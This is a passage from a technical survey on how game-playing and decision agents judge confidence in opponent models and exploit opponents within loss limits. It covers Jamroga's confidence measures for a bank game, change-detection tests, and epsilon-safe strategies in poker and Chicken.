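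An agent can allow for a lack of data by counting its observations. Counting doesn't help when the world changes, because a customer with a long, honest record may start to cheat. To notice such a change, the agent has to compare the profile's predictions with what the customer does.

### Why confidence is not a probability

Jamroga wants confidence to reflect how close a model is to reality, because the probability that a model is exactly true can be zero for useful and useless models alike. Suppose the true chance of cheating is 10.3%. A profile that puts it at 10% is accurate enough for choosing an offer, while one that puts it at 50% is useless, yet neither is exactly true.

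In *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, Wang (2001) adds that a probability of this kind can't represent ignorance. Giving a probability of zero to "this customer cheats 10% of the time" means believing that the statement is false, and an agent that has never met the customer has no reason to believe that. The probability would also be an estimate, so the agent would need another probability for how reliable it is, and so on without end.

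Pearl's *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987) takes the opposite view, arguing that ordinary probability models already contain the agent's confidence. One of his examples is a coin from a dishonest gambler's basement. An agent gives an 80% probability to the coin being fair, 10% to it landing heads 60% of the time, and 10% to it landing heads 40% of the time. The overall probability of heads is one half, the same as for an ordinary coin, but the agent is less sure of this figure because finding out how the gambler made the coin could change it. For Pearl, confidence depends on how widely the probability of heads varies across such possibilities. This variation doesn't matter for a single bet, where the agent should treat the coin as fair.

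This approach works when the agent can list the facts that would change its decision and give each a probability. The bank's agent could assign probabilities to "the account holder is logged in" and "a thief is logged in". The approach is less helpful when the customer behaves in a way nobody anticipated.

### Counting observations

Wang defines confidence as *w*/(*w* + *k*), where *w* is the amount of evidence so far and *k* is a constant. This is the evidence the agent has now as a share of what it will have after *k* more observations. If a customer has accepted 7 out of 10 offers and *k* is 1, the acceptance rate after the next answer will be either 7/11 or 8/11. The gap between these is 1/11, and the confidence is one minus the gap, or 10/11.

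Wang calls *k* a "personality parameter" and thinks it has no best value. A larger *k* makes the agent more cautious. With a steady 70/10/20 profile, the bank's agent waits for 11 observations before it prefers the risky offer when *k* = 1, and 21 when *k* = 2.

Confidence in a profile is closely related to the speed of learning. When the agent adds an observation to *n* earlier ones, the old profile gets a weight of *n*/(*n* + 1) and the new observation gets 1/(*n* + 1). *Learning with Confidence* (Richardson, 2025) analyses the second weight more generally, as a learner's trust in incoming information. It treats learning rates as one example and warns that this kind of confidence, too, is easy to mistake for a probability. An agent that counts observations trusts new information less and less, which is a mistake if the customer has changed.

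The count also doesn't reflect how accurate the profile needs to be. A customer who cheats 20% of the time has a 38% chance of cheating at most once in 10 rounds. The agent's confidence after 10 rounds is 0.909 regardless, even though mistaking 20% for 10% can lead to significant losses.

### Measures based on variance

Jamroga first followed a suggestion by Pearl and others to derive confidence from variance, and tried three versions.

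One version uses the fact that an estimated frequency varies less from sample to sample as the sample grows. With three possible answers and no discounting of old data, the variances of the three estimates sum to at most 2/(3*n*) after *n* observations. The confidence is (1 − 2/(3*n*))ᵐ, with *m* adjustable. For *m* = 2, it is 0.87 after 10 observations. This measure worked well in simulations, but not much better than *n*/(*n* + 1), and it too depends only on the amount of data.

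Another version averages over all possible sequences of future answers to estimate how much the profile could still change. The resulting confidence rose so fast that, with a fixed *m*, the agent behaved almost as if it had only the profile. Jamroga had to make *m* grow with the amount of data, as 10 + *n*^1.5, but the results were still slightly worse than with the simpler measures.

The remaining version was meant to detect changes in the customer. It uses the variance of the agent's past estimates, on the theory that if the agent still has to revise its profile a lot despite having plenty of data, the customer must be changing. But a profile made of counts becomes more stable as answers accumulate, whatever the customer does. After 30 answers that include 3 cheats, another cheat raises the estimated rate only from 10% to 12.9%. When simulated customers changed their behaviour every 30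 rounds, the agent's confidence kept rising even as its profile became less accurate. Jamroga concluded that an agent can't assess its beliefs well just by observing how they change.

This failure does not refute Pearl, who was interested in how much a belief would change under different conditions, not how much it had already changed.

### Comparing actual and expected surprise

Jamroga's more successful measure compares the profile with the customer's answers. If the profile gives an answer probability *p*, the agent's loss when the customer gives that answer is −log₂ *p*, a measure of surprise in bits. With the 70/10/20 profile, the loss is 0.515 for an acceptance, 3.32 for a cheat and 2.32 for a skip. If the profile is right, the average loss is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.16.

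A low loss does not by itself mean that the profile is right. With a profile of 50/25/25, the expected loss is 1.5. If the customer in fact always gives the most likely answer, the loss is only 1, although the profile is badly wrong. Jamroga therefore uses the difference between the actual and the expected loss:

*C*_log = 2^(−|*D*/*R*|).

*D* is the average of the actual loss minus the expected loss. *R* is the average difference between the largest and smallest possible losses, which for a single round is log₂(*p*_max/*p*_min). Both averages give less weight to older rounds. Jamroga used a decay rate of 0.9, so each round counts 0.9 times as much as the next, and an answer from 10 rounds ago counts about a third as much as the latest. The absolute value of *D* can't exceed *R*, so the confidence always lies between 0.5 and 1.

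Suppose a customer has a long record in which the weighted actual and expected losses have been equal, and then starts to cheat every time. This example keeps the profile at 70/10/20 to shorten the calculation. Each cheat has a loss 2.17 above the expected value, and *R* is log₂ 7 = 2.81. After *j* cheats in a row, the cheats make up 1 − 0.9ʲ of the weight in the averages.

| Cheats in a row | *D*/*R* | Confidence | Best offer |
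|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | risky |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.948 | risky |
| 2 | 0.147 | 0.903 | normal |
| 3 | 0.209 | 0.865 | safe |
| 10 | 0.502 | 0.706 | safe |

In practice the cheats also change the profile, so the agent switches to the safe offer even sooner. If the agent had measured its confidence as *n*/(*n* + 1), its confidence would have gone up after every cheat.

The log-loss measure is unreliable when the agent has few observations, and *n*/(*n* + 1) can't detect changes. Jamroga therefore sets the confidence to the smaller of the two. The agent trusts its profile only if it has enough data and the customer's recent answers fit the profile.

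The measure can fail to detect harmful changes in behavior because it does not account for the size of the payoffs. Suppose the profile is 70/15/15 and the customer starts to cheat whenever they would have skipped. A cheat and a skip have the same loss under this profile, so on average the confidence does not fall, but the expected payoff of the risky offer drops from 6.1 to −9.

Confidence can also fall when a customer's behaviour improves. If a customer with a long 70/10/20 record begins to accept every offer, the losses are lower than expected and the confidence falls towards 0.85. The agent then makes safe offers to an honest customer until the customer's profile reflects the new behaviour.

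### The simulations

Jamroga ran one million simulated interactions of 100 rounds for each setting. He used five types of customer:

- Static customers have random probabilities that stay the same.
- Linear customers drift steadily from one random set of probabilities to another.
- Stepping customers drift in the same way, but in jumps every 30 rounds.
- Cheaters always cheat.
- Malicious customers behave like static ones for 30 rounds and then always cheat.

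The experiments used several payoff tables. In the list below, "original" and "milder" refer to the two versions of the bank game from earlier sections. The tests of the confidence measures used a third version, in which the payoffs for accept, cheat and skip were 30/−100/1 for the risky offer, 6/−20/1 for the normal offer and 1.5/−1/1 for the safe offer.

| Experiment | Payoffs | Two-model agent compared with profile alone |
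|---|---|---|
| Confidence measures, static customers | third version | much safer in the first 25 rounds, similar afterwards |
| Customers whose answers don't depend on the offer | original and milder | almost never worse, and much safer after sudden changes |
| Cheater, with exploration | original | lost 86.9 less in the first 15 rounds |
| Static customers, with exploration | original | too cautious |
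| Opponent who always picks the most damaging reply | three-by-three game | 93.6 better off after 50 rounds |

In the tests of the confidence measures, an agent that relied on the worst-case model earned 0.5 a round. An agent that relied on the profile needed about 15 rounds to do better. In the middle rounds, the two-model agents earned more than either. A fixed confidence of 0.5 or 0.7 gave almost the same results as the worst-case model alone, and a fixed 0.9 prevented few of the early losses.

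Jamroga also simulated an agent that no one could build in practice, whose confidence was one minus the actual average error of its profile. It did best, especially at the start. This supports his view that confidence should measure closeness to reality.

For the three-by-three game, the agent mixed its best reply to the profile with the maxmin strategy. Jamroga adjusted the confidence *C* for this mixture. Values up to 0.4 stayed the same, and above that the agent used 0.4 or 3*C* − 1.9, whichever was larger. As printed, the formula gives values above 1 once *C* passes 0.967, so it needs a cap. The opponent could predict the agent's probabilities but not its move. The two-model agent had an advantage of about 1.9 a round but was again too cautious against static opponents.

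Jamroga tried mixing strategies against stepping customers in the bank game, but it did not work. He suggests that either the method doesn't suit this game or it needs a different confidence measure. The earlier calculations for this game support the first explanation.

With a million runs per setting, chance is very unlikely to explain these results. The set-up is a more serious concern because it favours a cautious agent. The random customers were equally likely, on average, to accept, cheat or skip, and a risky offer to such a customer loses about 23. A bank with mostly honest customers would gain less from the worst-case model and lose more business to excessive caution.

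The agent with only a profile was also a weak competitor in the first tests, because it estimated probabilities from plain frequencies. After a single acceptance, it estimated that the customer would always accept, and made the risky offer. If it had started with one imaginary answer of each kind, it would have waited for three acceptances in a row before making that offer. Some of the two-model agent's early advantage may therefore come from the profile-only agent's crude estimates.

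Jamroga set the decay rate, the adjustment for mixed strategies and the other parameters by hand, and the games have only three actions per player. He calls the confidence measure imperfect.

### When caution prevents learning

When Jamroga let customers respond differently to different offers, the agent had to learn about each offer separately. It then had to balance using what it knew against exploring, which means trying actions to learn more about them.

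The agents explored by choosing offers at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(eval(*a*)/*T*), where eval(*a*) is the score of offer *a* and *T* is a "temperature" that started at 100 and fell by 20% each round. At a high temperature, an agent is almost equally likely to make any offer, and at a low one it nearly always makes the offer with the highest score.

After 10 rounds, the temperature is about 10.7. If the two-model agent has not yet tried the risky offer, it has no confidence in its profile for that offer and scores it at −100. The safe offer scores at least 0, so the agent is more than 11,000 times as likely to choose it. An agent that has only a profile, and starts with equal probabilities for all three answers, scores an untried risky offer at −23.2. If it has not tried the safe offer either, it is only about 9 times as likely to choose the safe offer as the risky one.

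The two-model agent can therefore get stuck at low confidence, because low confidence leads it to make safe offers, which provide no data about risky ones. This explains why it was too cautious with static customers. The same caution saved it 86.9 against a cheater, less than the loss from a single risky offer that goes wrong.

Whether exploration is worth the risk depends on how long the customer stays. If a customer follows the 70/10/20 profile, the bank earns 10.65 more per round from risky offers than from safe ones, so about ten rounds make up for a loss of 100. Jamroga suggests rewarding the agent for reaching high confidence in its most specific models, so that it would learn how much to explore. He did not test the idea, and such a reward would not limit the agent's losses while it explored.

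### Calibration and newer tests

One way to check a profile is to test whether it is calibrated, meaning that answers it predicts with 10% probability occur about 10% of the time. The log-loss measure is a rough test of this, since a calibrated profile's actual and expected losses are equal on average. But a check over the whole record can miss a change in behavior. If a customer never cheats in 90 rounds and then cheats 10 times in a row, a constant prediction of 10% is perfectly calibrated over the 100 rounds. An agent needs to know when a recent departure from the profile is large enough to matter.

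Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a test with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. The test tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis being tested. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An agent can therefore check the total after every round and raise an alarm when it reaches 20. Repeating an ordinary statistical test every round would keep increasing the risk of a false alarm.

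The main version tests whether the players in a repeated game are in a Nash equilibrium. In each round, the program multiplies the stake by 1 − λ*X*, where *X* is the player's payoff minus what another action would have earned, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The stake grows if the other action would repeatedly have earned more. The program keeps a separate stake for each action of each player and raises the alarm threshold to allow for the number of stakes.

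Gauthier and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the average detection time. With two players who have three actions each, and a false-alarm limit of 5%, the threshold is 120. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the upper limit is about 350 rounds when a player could gain 0.5 a round by switching, and about 10,700 when the gain is 0.1. Actual detection may be much faster, but the guarantee is of little use for an interaction of 100 rounds.

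The paper extends the method to testing whether players follow a specified strategy, and the bank could test a customer's profile in a similar way. Suppose the profile gives probabilities of 70% for accepting, 10% for cheating and 20% for skipping, but the bank suspects they are 40%, 40% and 20%. After each answer, the bank multiplies the stake by the answer's suspected probability divided by its probability in the profile. This factor is 4 for a cheat, 4/7 for an acceptance and 1 for a skip. Starting from a stake of 1, three cheats in a row raise it to 64 and set off the alarm. But after 30 normal rounds with 21 acceptances and 3 cheats, the stake is only about 0.0005, and it would take eight more cheats in a row to set off the alarm.

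The test is slow here because its result depends on the whole record. For repeated games, Gauthier and colleagues assume that the players draw their actions from the same distribution in every round, so their limit on detection time does not cover a customer who changes halfway. A classical method called CUSUM handles such changes by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Three cheats in a row are then always enough to set off the alarm. But the bank gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms, and a customer who sticks to the 70/10/20 profile will set off the alarm at least once every 1,100 rounds or so on average.

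In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) measured this trade-off between speed and false alarms in a simulation where two agents learned to cooperate. A "speaker" saw the colour of the target and sent a message, and a "listener" had to move to the target. After 20,000 of 40,000 episodes, the researchers changed either the rewards or the colours. Their detector, PPR, uses only the agents' rewards. It smooths them over eight episodes, calculates how strongly the smoothed values fluctuate, and tests whether recent fluctuations differ from earlier ones. The table shows averages over three runs in which the rewards changed.

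| Detector | Delay in episodes | Alarms before the change | Further alarms after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | 251 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Smoothed rewards only | 104 | 298.3 | 286.3 |
| Raw rewards | 18,424, in one run of three | 0 | 0 |

The detector with only smoothed rewards looks the fastest, but it raised a false alarm about every 67 episodes before anything had changed, so we would expect it to raise an alarm within about 100 episodes of the change by chance. PPR raised a false alarm only about every 1,900 episodes, so its delay of 251 episodes is better evidence that it detected something. The results were similar for the change of colours, where PPR's delay was 262 episodes. The delay varied widely between runs, and three runs of one small task are too few to show how well the method works elsewhere.

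A detector that relies on rewards can also miss changes that matter. When the bank makes a safe offer, it earns 0.5 whether the customer accepts or skips. If a customer who used to skip every offer began to accept them all, the bank's earnings from safe offers would not change, although risky offers would now be very profitable. The bank's agent can avoid this problem by monitoring the customer's answers, as the log-loss measure does.

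After an alarm, the agent must also decide how much of its old profile to keep. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva treat that as a separate problem. A confidence value instead reduces the profile's weight gradually and can restore it later. The absence of an alarm doesn't justify trusting a new profile, because the gambler's stake in the bank example can't exceed 16 after two rounds, even if the profile is completely wrong. An agent that uses such a test still needs a measure like *n*/(*n* + 1) for customers it has just met.

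## Exploiting an opponent within a fixed loss limit

Jamroga's weighted rule doesn't limit how much an agent can lose, however well the agent measures its confidence. Other researchers have the agent first fix the average loss it would accept against the most damaging opponent, then look for the most profitable strategy within that limit. Most of this work is about poker, where an agent can win a lot from weak players but also lose a lot if it misjudges them.

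### The value of a game

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. The value of the game to a player is the expected payoff that a maxmin strategy guarantees:

*v* = max over *s* of min over *b* of *u*(*s*, *b*).

John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that if the most one player can guarantee is *v*, the other can guarantee −*v*, so neither can expect more against a faultless opponent. A pair of maxmin strategies, one for each player, also forms a Nash equilibrium, and game theorists often call them equilibrium strategies. The value can be negative. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) uses the example of Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Even with perfect play, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of the opening stake per hand, because the second player sees the first player's move before choosing.

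Equilibrium play is the safe default in these games, but it may earn little from the opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the equilibrium strategy plays each move with probability 1/3. It earns 0 on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock.

To earn more, the agent has to accept some risk. The exploitability of a strategy is the gap between the value of the game and the strategy's worst-case payoff:

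ex(*s*) = *v* − min over *b* of *u*(*s*, *b*).

A strategy is ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε, where ε is now an amount of payoff rather than a weight. An ε-safe best response to an opponent model is the ε-safe strategy with the highest payoff against that model. Hodges and Lehmann proposed the same compromise for statistical decisions in 1952.

Suppose the agent's model of its opponent is 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, and its limit is 0.1 a round.

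| Strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Equilibrium 90%, always paper 10% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Best within the limit | 0.333 | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Always paper | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

Mixing the equilibrium with "always paper" earns only half of what the loss limit allows. Let *R*, *P* and *S* be the agent's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. Its gain against the model is 0.25 × (*P* − *S*). An opponent who always plays scissors wins *P* − *R* on average, and one who always plays paper wins *R* − *S*. The limit caps each of these at 0.1, so their sum, *P* − *S*, is at most 0.2 and the gain is at most 0.05. The mixture loses 0.1 to scissors but nothing to paper, so its *P* − *S* is only 0.1 and its gain is 0.025. The best strategy takes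 probability only from scissors, the agent's worst move against the modelled opponent.

A full best response to a model of one opponent can lose heavily to others, even when the model comes from a great deal of data. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) modelled seven poker programs, typically from 5 million hands each, and computed an approximate best response to each model. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750. The response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 from A60 but lost between 305 and 701 to each of the other six programs. A60 also beat all six of the responses to other programs. An approximate equilibrium strategy lost to none of the seven programs, but it won only 93 from A60.

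### Restricted Nash response

Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling introduced ε-safe strategies in 2004. According to Johanson and colleagues, computing the best ε-safe strategy was infeasible even for moderately sized games, and McCracken and Bowling's method had been used only to play rock-paper-scissors.

Johanson and colleagues found a way to use standard equilibrium algorithms instead. They imagine facing a new version of a familiar program, expecting it to play 75% of hands exactly like the old version but not knowing how it will play the rest. In the modified game, the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play freely, and the agent can't tell whether the opponent is following the model. A restricted Nash response is the agent's equilibrium strategy in this game. At *p* = 0 it is an equilibrium strategy of the original game, and at *p* = 1 it is a best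 response to the model.

Since the opponent's free play does as much harm as possible, the agent is maximising

*p* · *u*(*s*, model) + (1 − *p*) · min over *b* of *u*(*s*, *b*).

This is the weighted form of the Hodges-Lehmann rule, with 1 − *p* as the weight of the worst case. Johanson and colleagues prove that for any *p* above 0, a restricted Nash response is an ε-safe best response for some ε, meaning that no equally or less exploitable strategy earns more against the model.

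The agent still controls its exploitability only indirectly. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the response is the equilibrium strategy for any *p* below 2/3. Between 2/3 and 8/9, it plays rock a third of the time and paper the rest, and above 8/9 it always plays paper. Its exploitability therefore jumps from 0 to 0.33 and then to 1. The best strategy for a limit of 0.1 appears only at *p* = 2/3, where it ties with many others. Poker has far more strategies, so the trade-off is smoother. Johanson and colleagues found that an agent could often become much less exploitable while giving up only a little of its profit.

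A simple argument does give a bound. Let *G* be the response's gain over the value of the game if the model is right, and *E* its exploitability. Measured from the value of the game, its weighted score is *p* · *G* − (1 − *p*) · *E*. An equilibrium strategy has no exploitability and never earns less than the value, so its score is at least 0. The restricted Nash response has the highest score, so

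*E* ≤ *G* · *p*/(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.5, for example, the agent can't risk more per hand than *G*, the amount it would gain if the model were right. If the real opponent differs from the model, the agent may take this risk without getting the gain.

Models built from small samples cause this problem. In Johanson and Bowling (2009), *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, the opponent was a slightly too aggressive poker program, and the best possible counter-strategy could win 28 thousandths of a bet per game from it. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising *p* made the response both more exploitable and less profitable. Even a million games did not help if the program had played them against itself, because many situations never came up in those games, and for these the model predicted a call by default.

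Their solution, the data-biased response, uses a separate *p* for each situation the opponent may face, based on how much the agent trusts its data there. If the agent has no data for a situation, it can set *p* to 0 and plan for the opponent's most damaging play instead of relying on a guess. Jamroga's confidence value instead applies to a whole profile.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

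An agent with a limit of 0.1 a round can still lose 100 on average over 1,000 rounds. In a repeated game, it can follow a stricter rule by Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm, which Jeary and Turrini describe in detail. The agent keeps an account *k*, which starts at 0. In each round, it plays the most profitable strategy whose exploitability is at most *k*. After seeing the opponent's move *b*, it adds

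*u*(*s*, *b*) − *v*

to the account, where *s* is the strategy it used. The account can't fall below zero, because the agent never risks more than is in it. Over the whole match, the agent's expected payoff is therefore at least the value of the game.

The account grows only through "gifts", mistakes that lower the opponent's expected payoff even against equilibrium play. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because the equilibrium strategy has an expected payoff of exactly 0 against every move. The account therefore stays at 0, and the agent never departs from equilibrium play, even if the opponent plays rock every time.

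Suppose instead that the opponent sometimes shows their hand too late and forfeits the round. Each forfeit adds 1 to the account, which is enough for one round of "always paper". If the opponent then plays rock, the account rises from 1 to 2. If they play scissors, it falls to 0 and the agent goes back to equilibrium play.

The account must record the expected payoff of the agent's mixed strategy, not its actual winnings, because otherwise the agent would count lucky wins as the opponent's mistakes. For example, an agent that plays the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors wins the first round with probability 1/3. If it then risks those winnings by always playing paper, an opponent who expects this will play scissors. Over the two rounds, the agent loses 1/3 on average to an opponent who has made no mistake.

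In poker, the agent sees only what the opponent does in the situations that arise. To stay safe, it assumes the opponent would have done as much harm as possible in every other situation.

McCracken and Bowling's earlier rule keeps a similar account but adds a small allowance each round, such as 0.1/*t* in round *t*. This lets the agent exploit an opponent in ordinary rock-paper-scissors too. The allowances add up to about 0.75 over 1,000 rounds, and the average loss they permit per round shrinks towards zero as the match gets longer. But in any given match, the agent's expected payoff can still fall below the value of the game, which Jeary and Turrini consider the rule's main drawback.

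### Approximate equilibria and large games

Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule requires at least one exact equilibrium strategy, and existing methods cannot compute one for a game as large as no-limit Texas hold'em. Programs usually solve a simplified version and transfer the result to the full game. Jeary and Turrini adapt the rule by replacing *v* with *v*′, the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the agent has, and call the resulting guarantee "prime-safety".

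They tested the idea on Kuhn poker with six cards, using strategies from both the full game and smaller versions. They played 40,000 matches of 1,000 hands each per setting. One opponent played at random throughout, and another did so for 100 hands before switching to the most damaging reply. The table gives the agent's average payoff per hand.

| Source of the agent's strategy | Guarantee *v*′ | Random opponent, without → with the rule | Switching opponent, without → with the rule |
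|---|---|---|---|
| Six-card game | −0.061 | 0.141 → 0.270 | −0.041 → −0.035 |
| Three-card game | −0.098 | 0.036 → 0.481 | −0.085 → −0.047 |

Oddly, the agent with the worse strategy won more from the random opponent once it used the rule, probably because its guarantee is lower. Any expected payoff above −0.098 counts as a gift, so its account grows faster and it can take bigger risks. This accounting also lets a clever opponent win more from it.

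In *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014) try to make restricted responses practical for large games by computing them from random samples of the game tree. The sampling method learned faster than the standard method in smaller games, and in full-size limit poker its strategies won more from flawed opponents than equilibrium play did.

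A program can also look a few moves ahead during play and estimate the value of the positions it reaches, instead of computing the whole strategy in advance. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, combine this search with a restricted Nash response. They prove the bound *E* ≤ *G* · *p*/(1 − *p*), plus terms for errors in the estimates. In Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker with six cards and two betting rounds, exploitability at *p* = 0.5 rarely reached a tenth of the gain. But with imperfect value estimates and a nearly faultless opponent, exploitability could exceed the gain.

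This guarantee requires a lot of computation because the search has to keep the parts of the game it has already solved. Milec and colleagues show that common shortcuts, which discard those parts, can overestimate or underestimate the strategy's exploitability. The total work grows with the square of the game's length, which is manageable for poker but not for a long game such as Stratego.

The search also assumes perfect play beyond the last move it examines, so it misses later mistakes. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) describe an opponent who always gives up a few moves after hearing "please let me win". A search that stops one move too early will never find this weakness. Their method estimates how well each of a small set of strategies would do in the rest of the game, assuming the opponent follows the opponent model there. Against opponents who made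 such late mistakes, it more than doubled the agent's payoff.

### Checking each strategy before playing it

The safety of many of these methods depends on how they construct the strategy, and for some it also depends on the opponent model. In *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, for example, the agent considers a set of strategies that probably contains the opponent's real one, so its payoff is above the maxmin level only with high probability. In Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), the agent instead measures the exploitability of each complete strategy before playing it and discards any strategy that exceeds the limit, however promising it looks.

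In the main experiment, the agent plays 800 hands of Leduc hold'em against an unknown opponent, with a loss limit of 0.15 chips per hand. It starts with equilibrium play and reconsiders its strategy at six points during the match.

First, it looks for evidence that the opponent is departing from equilibrium. It sorts situations into 12 groups by the strength of the opponent's cards and whether the opponent is facing a raise. It tracks 30 frequencies within these groups, such as how often the opponent raises with a weak hand. When it can't see the opponent's cards, it spreads the observation over the hands the opponent could have.

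Like the gambler's test of Gauthier and colleagues, this method must stay reliable however often the agent checks the evidence. The agent therefore uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% probability that every interval contains the true frequency. These intervals are wider than ordinary 95% confidence intervals, and Li and Huang widen them further by dividing the 5% risk of error among the 30 frequencies. By their formula, the interval extends about 0.23 on either side of the observed frequency after 100 observations, and about 0.07 after 1,000.

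The agent accepts a deviation only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Suppose an equilibrium player would raise 10% of the time in some group of situations, and this opponent has raised in 28% of 1,000 cases. The interval runs from about 21% to 35%, which is entirely above 20%, so the agent accepts that the opponent raises too often. It then assumes the smallest deviation in the interval, a raising frequency of 21% rather than 28%. Where it has not confirmed a deviation, it assumes equilibrium play.

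The agent then computes data-biased responses to this model, using the same *p* in every situation, and gradually tries higher values of *p*. For each candidate strategy *s*, it searches the whole game tree for the opponent's best reply and calculates

*B*(*s*) = max over *b* of *u*_opp(*s*, *b*) − *v*_opp,

where *u*_opp is the opponent's payoff and *v*_opp is the value of the game to the opponent. This is the exploitability of *s*, which Li and Huang call its certificate. The agent may play *s* only if *B*(*s*) is at most the limit ε.

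Their main proposition is that if the agent plays exactly the strategy it checked, its expected payoff in each hand is at least *v* − *B*(*s*), and so at least *v* − ε. This holds against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy and adapts to it. The reason is that, by the definition of *B*, no opponent can expect to win more than *v*_opp + *B*(*s*), and in a zero-sum game the agent loses exactly what the opponent wins. The proof doesn't use the opponent model, so a bad model can reduce the agent's profit but cannot raise its expected loss above the limit.

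The limit applies to the expected loss per hand, so a limit of 0.15 chips permits an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands, whereas Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule permits no expected loss below the value of the game. Bad luck can make the actual loss larger than the expected one. The program also computes the value of the game only approximately, so the guarantee has to allow for that error.

### How much the agent gains

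Li and Huang tested the method on 24 artificial opponents, with ten matches against each. Half of the opponents made one or two glaring mistakes, such as folding the best possible hand, and the other half deviated slightly from equilibrium everywhere. The gains below are averages per hand over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Gain in chips | Opponents it profits from | Highest exploitability |
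|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Yes-or-no rule | 0.034 | 11 | not checked |
| Half equilibrium, half best response to the model | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Data-biased response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's agent | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |

An agent following the yes-or-no rule plays the equilibrium strategy, occasionally tests a suspected weakness, and switches to a full best response once its winnings confirm the suspicion. Li and Huang's agent gained 6.2 times as much, largely because the rule is weak. The agent following it never switched against any of the 12 opponents with small, widespread deviations. Li and Huang's agent earned about 18% of what it could have won with perfect knowledge of its opponents.

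The fixed mixture earned slightly more than Li and Huang's agent, but its exploitability was 2.04, almost 14 times the limit. Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can happen. If the model has the opponent playing 34% rock, 33% paper and 33% scissors, the best response is "always paper". This gains only 0.01 if the model is right, yet its exploitability is 1, the highest possible. Playing this strategy half the time is dangerous even though the opponent barely differs from an equilibrium player.

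A stronger baseline, the data-biased response with *p* fixed at 0.5, earned nearly as much as Li and Huang's agent and happened to stay within the limit. But in a test with six of the opponents, the same method with *p* = 0.7 reached an exploitability of 0.248. The main benefit of the check is that the agent doesn't have to guess in advance which *p* will be safe.

Li and Huang also audited 36,000 hands in three games against opponents that adapted to the agent. One opponent computed the most damaging reply whenever the agent changed its strategy. Another played badly at first to lure the agent away from equilibrium, then exploited the change. In Leduc hold'em, the agent lost 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent, compared with 1.25 for a version without a loss limit. The expected loss never exceeded the certificate by more than the permitted numerical error of 0.005. The guarantee follows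 mathematically if the check is correct, so the audit is mainly evidence that the program works as intended.

However, the agent is slow to find weaknesses. It needs roughly a thousand observations to confirm an increase in a frequency from 10% to 28%, but 800 hands provide only 40 to 155 per group. The problem was worse in a larger version of Leduc with five ranks of cards. Among 12 opponents with small, widespread deviations, the agent confirmed none after 800 hands, one after 2,400 and four after 5,000. Three opponents had a glaring mistake, and an ideal response could have won at least 1.30 chips per hand from it. The agent won nothing from them in 800 hands because the situation where they made the mistake came up too rarely.

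All three games are also tiny compared with ordinary poker. In Leduc, the check takes about 3 milliseconds and computing a candidate strategy takes 6.6 seconds, but both require the complete game tree. Li and Huang leave approximate checks for larger games to future work. The agent also has to know the rules. A certificate for the official game doesn't cover losses that could occur if an opponent can swap a card for one hidden in a sleeve, as in Jamroga's bridge example.

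### More players and shared interests

In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium play and maxmin play are the same, so the value of the game is a natural reference point for measuring losses. This no longer holds when the players' interests partly coincide or when there are more than two players. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) illustrates the problem with the game of Chicken. Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite sides, and each can swerve or go straight. The game is symmetric, and the table gives one driver's payoffs.

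| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Go straight | 1 | −10 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 0.9 and has an expected payoff of −0.1. If each driver follows the equilibrium that favours them, they crash. The mixed equilibrium strategy isn't safe either. Against someone who always goes straight, its expected payoff is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9, while a driver who always swerves never gets less than −1. But always swerving is too cautious if the other driver is likely to swerve as well.

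In Ganzfried's "safe equilibrium", the agent plays a best response to an opponent who it assumes does as much harm as possible with probability ε and otherwise acts in their own best interest. The harmful behaviour can represent malice or stupidity, but also an opponent who values the outcomes differently or is following another equilibrium. In Chicken, the agent can keep the mixed equilibrium strategy if ε is at most 0.1, and above that it should always swerve. Ganzfried proves that every finite game has a safe equilibrium for every ε. Finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient general method is known.

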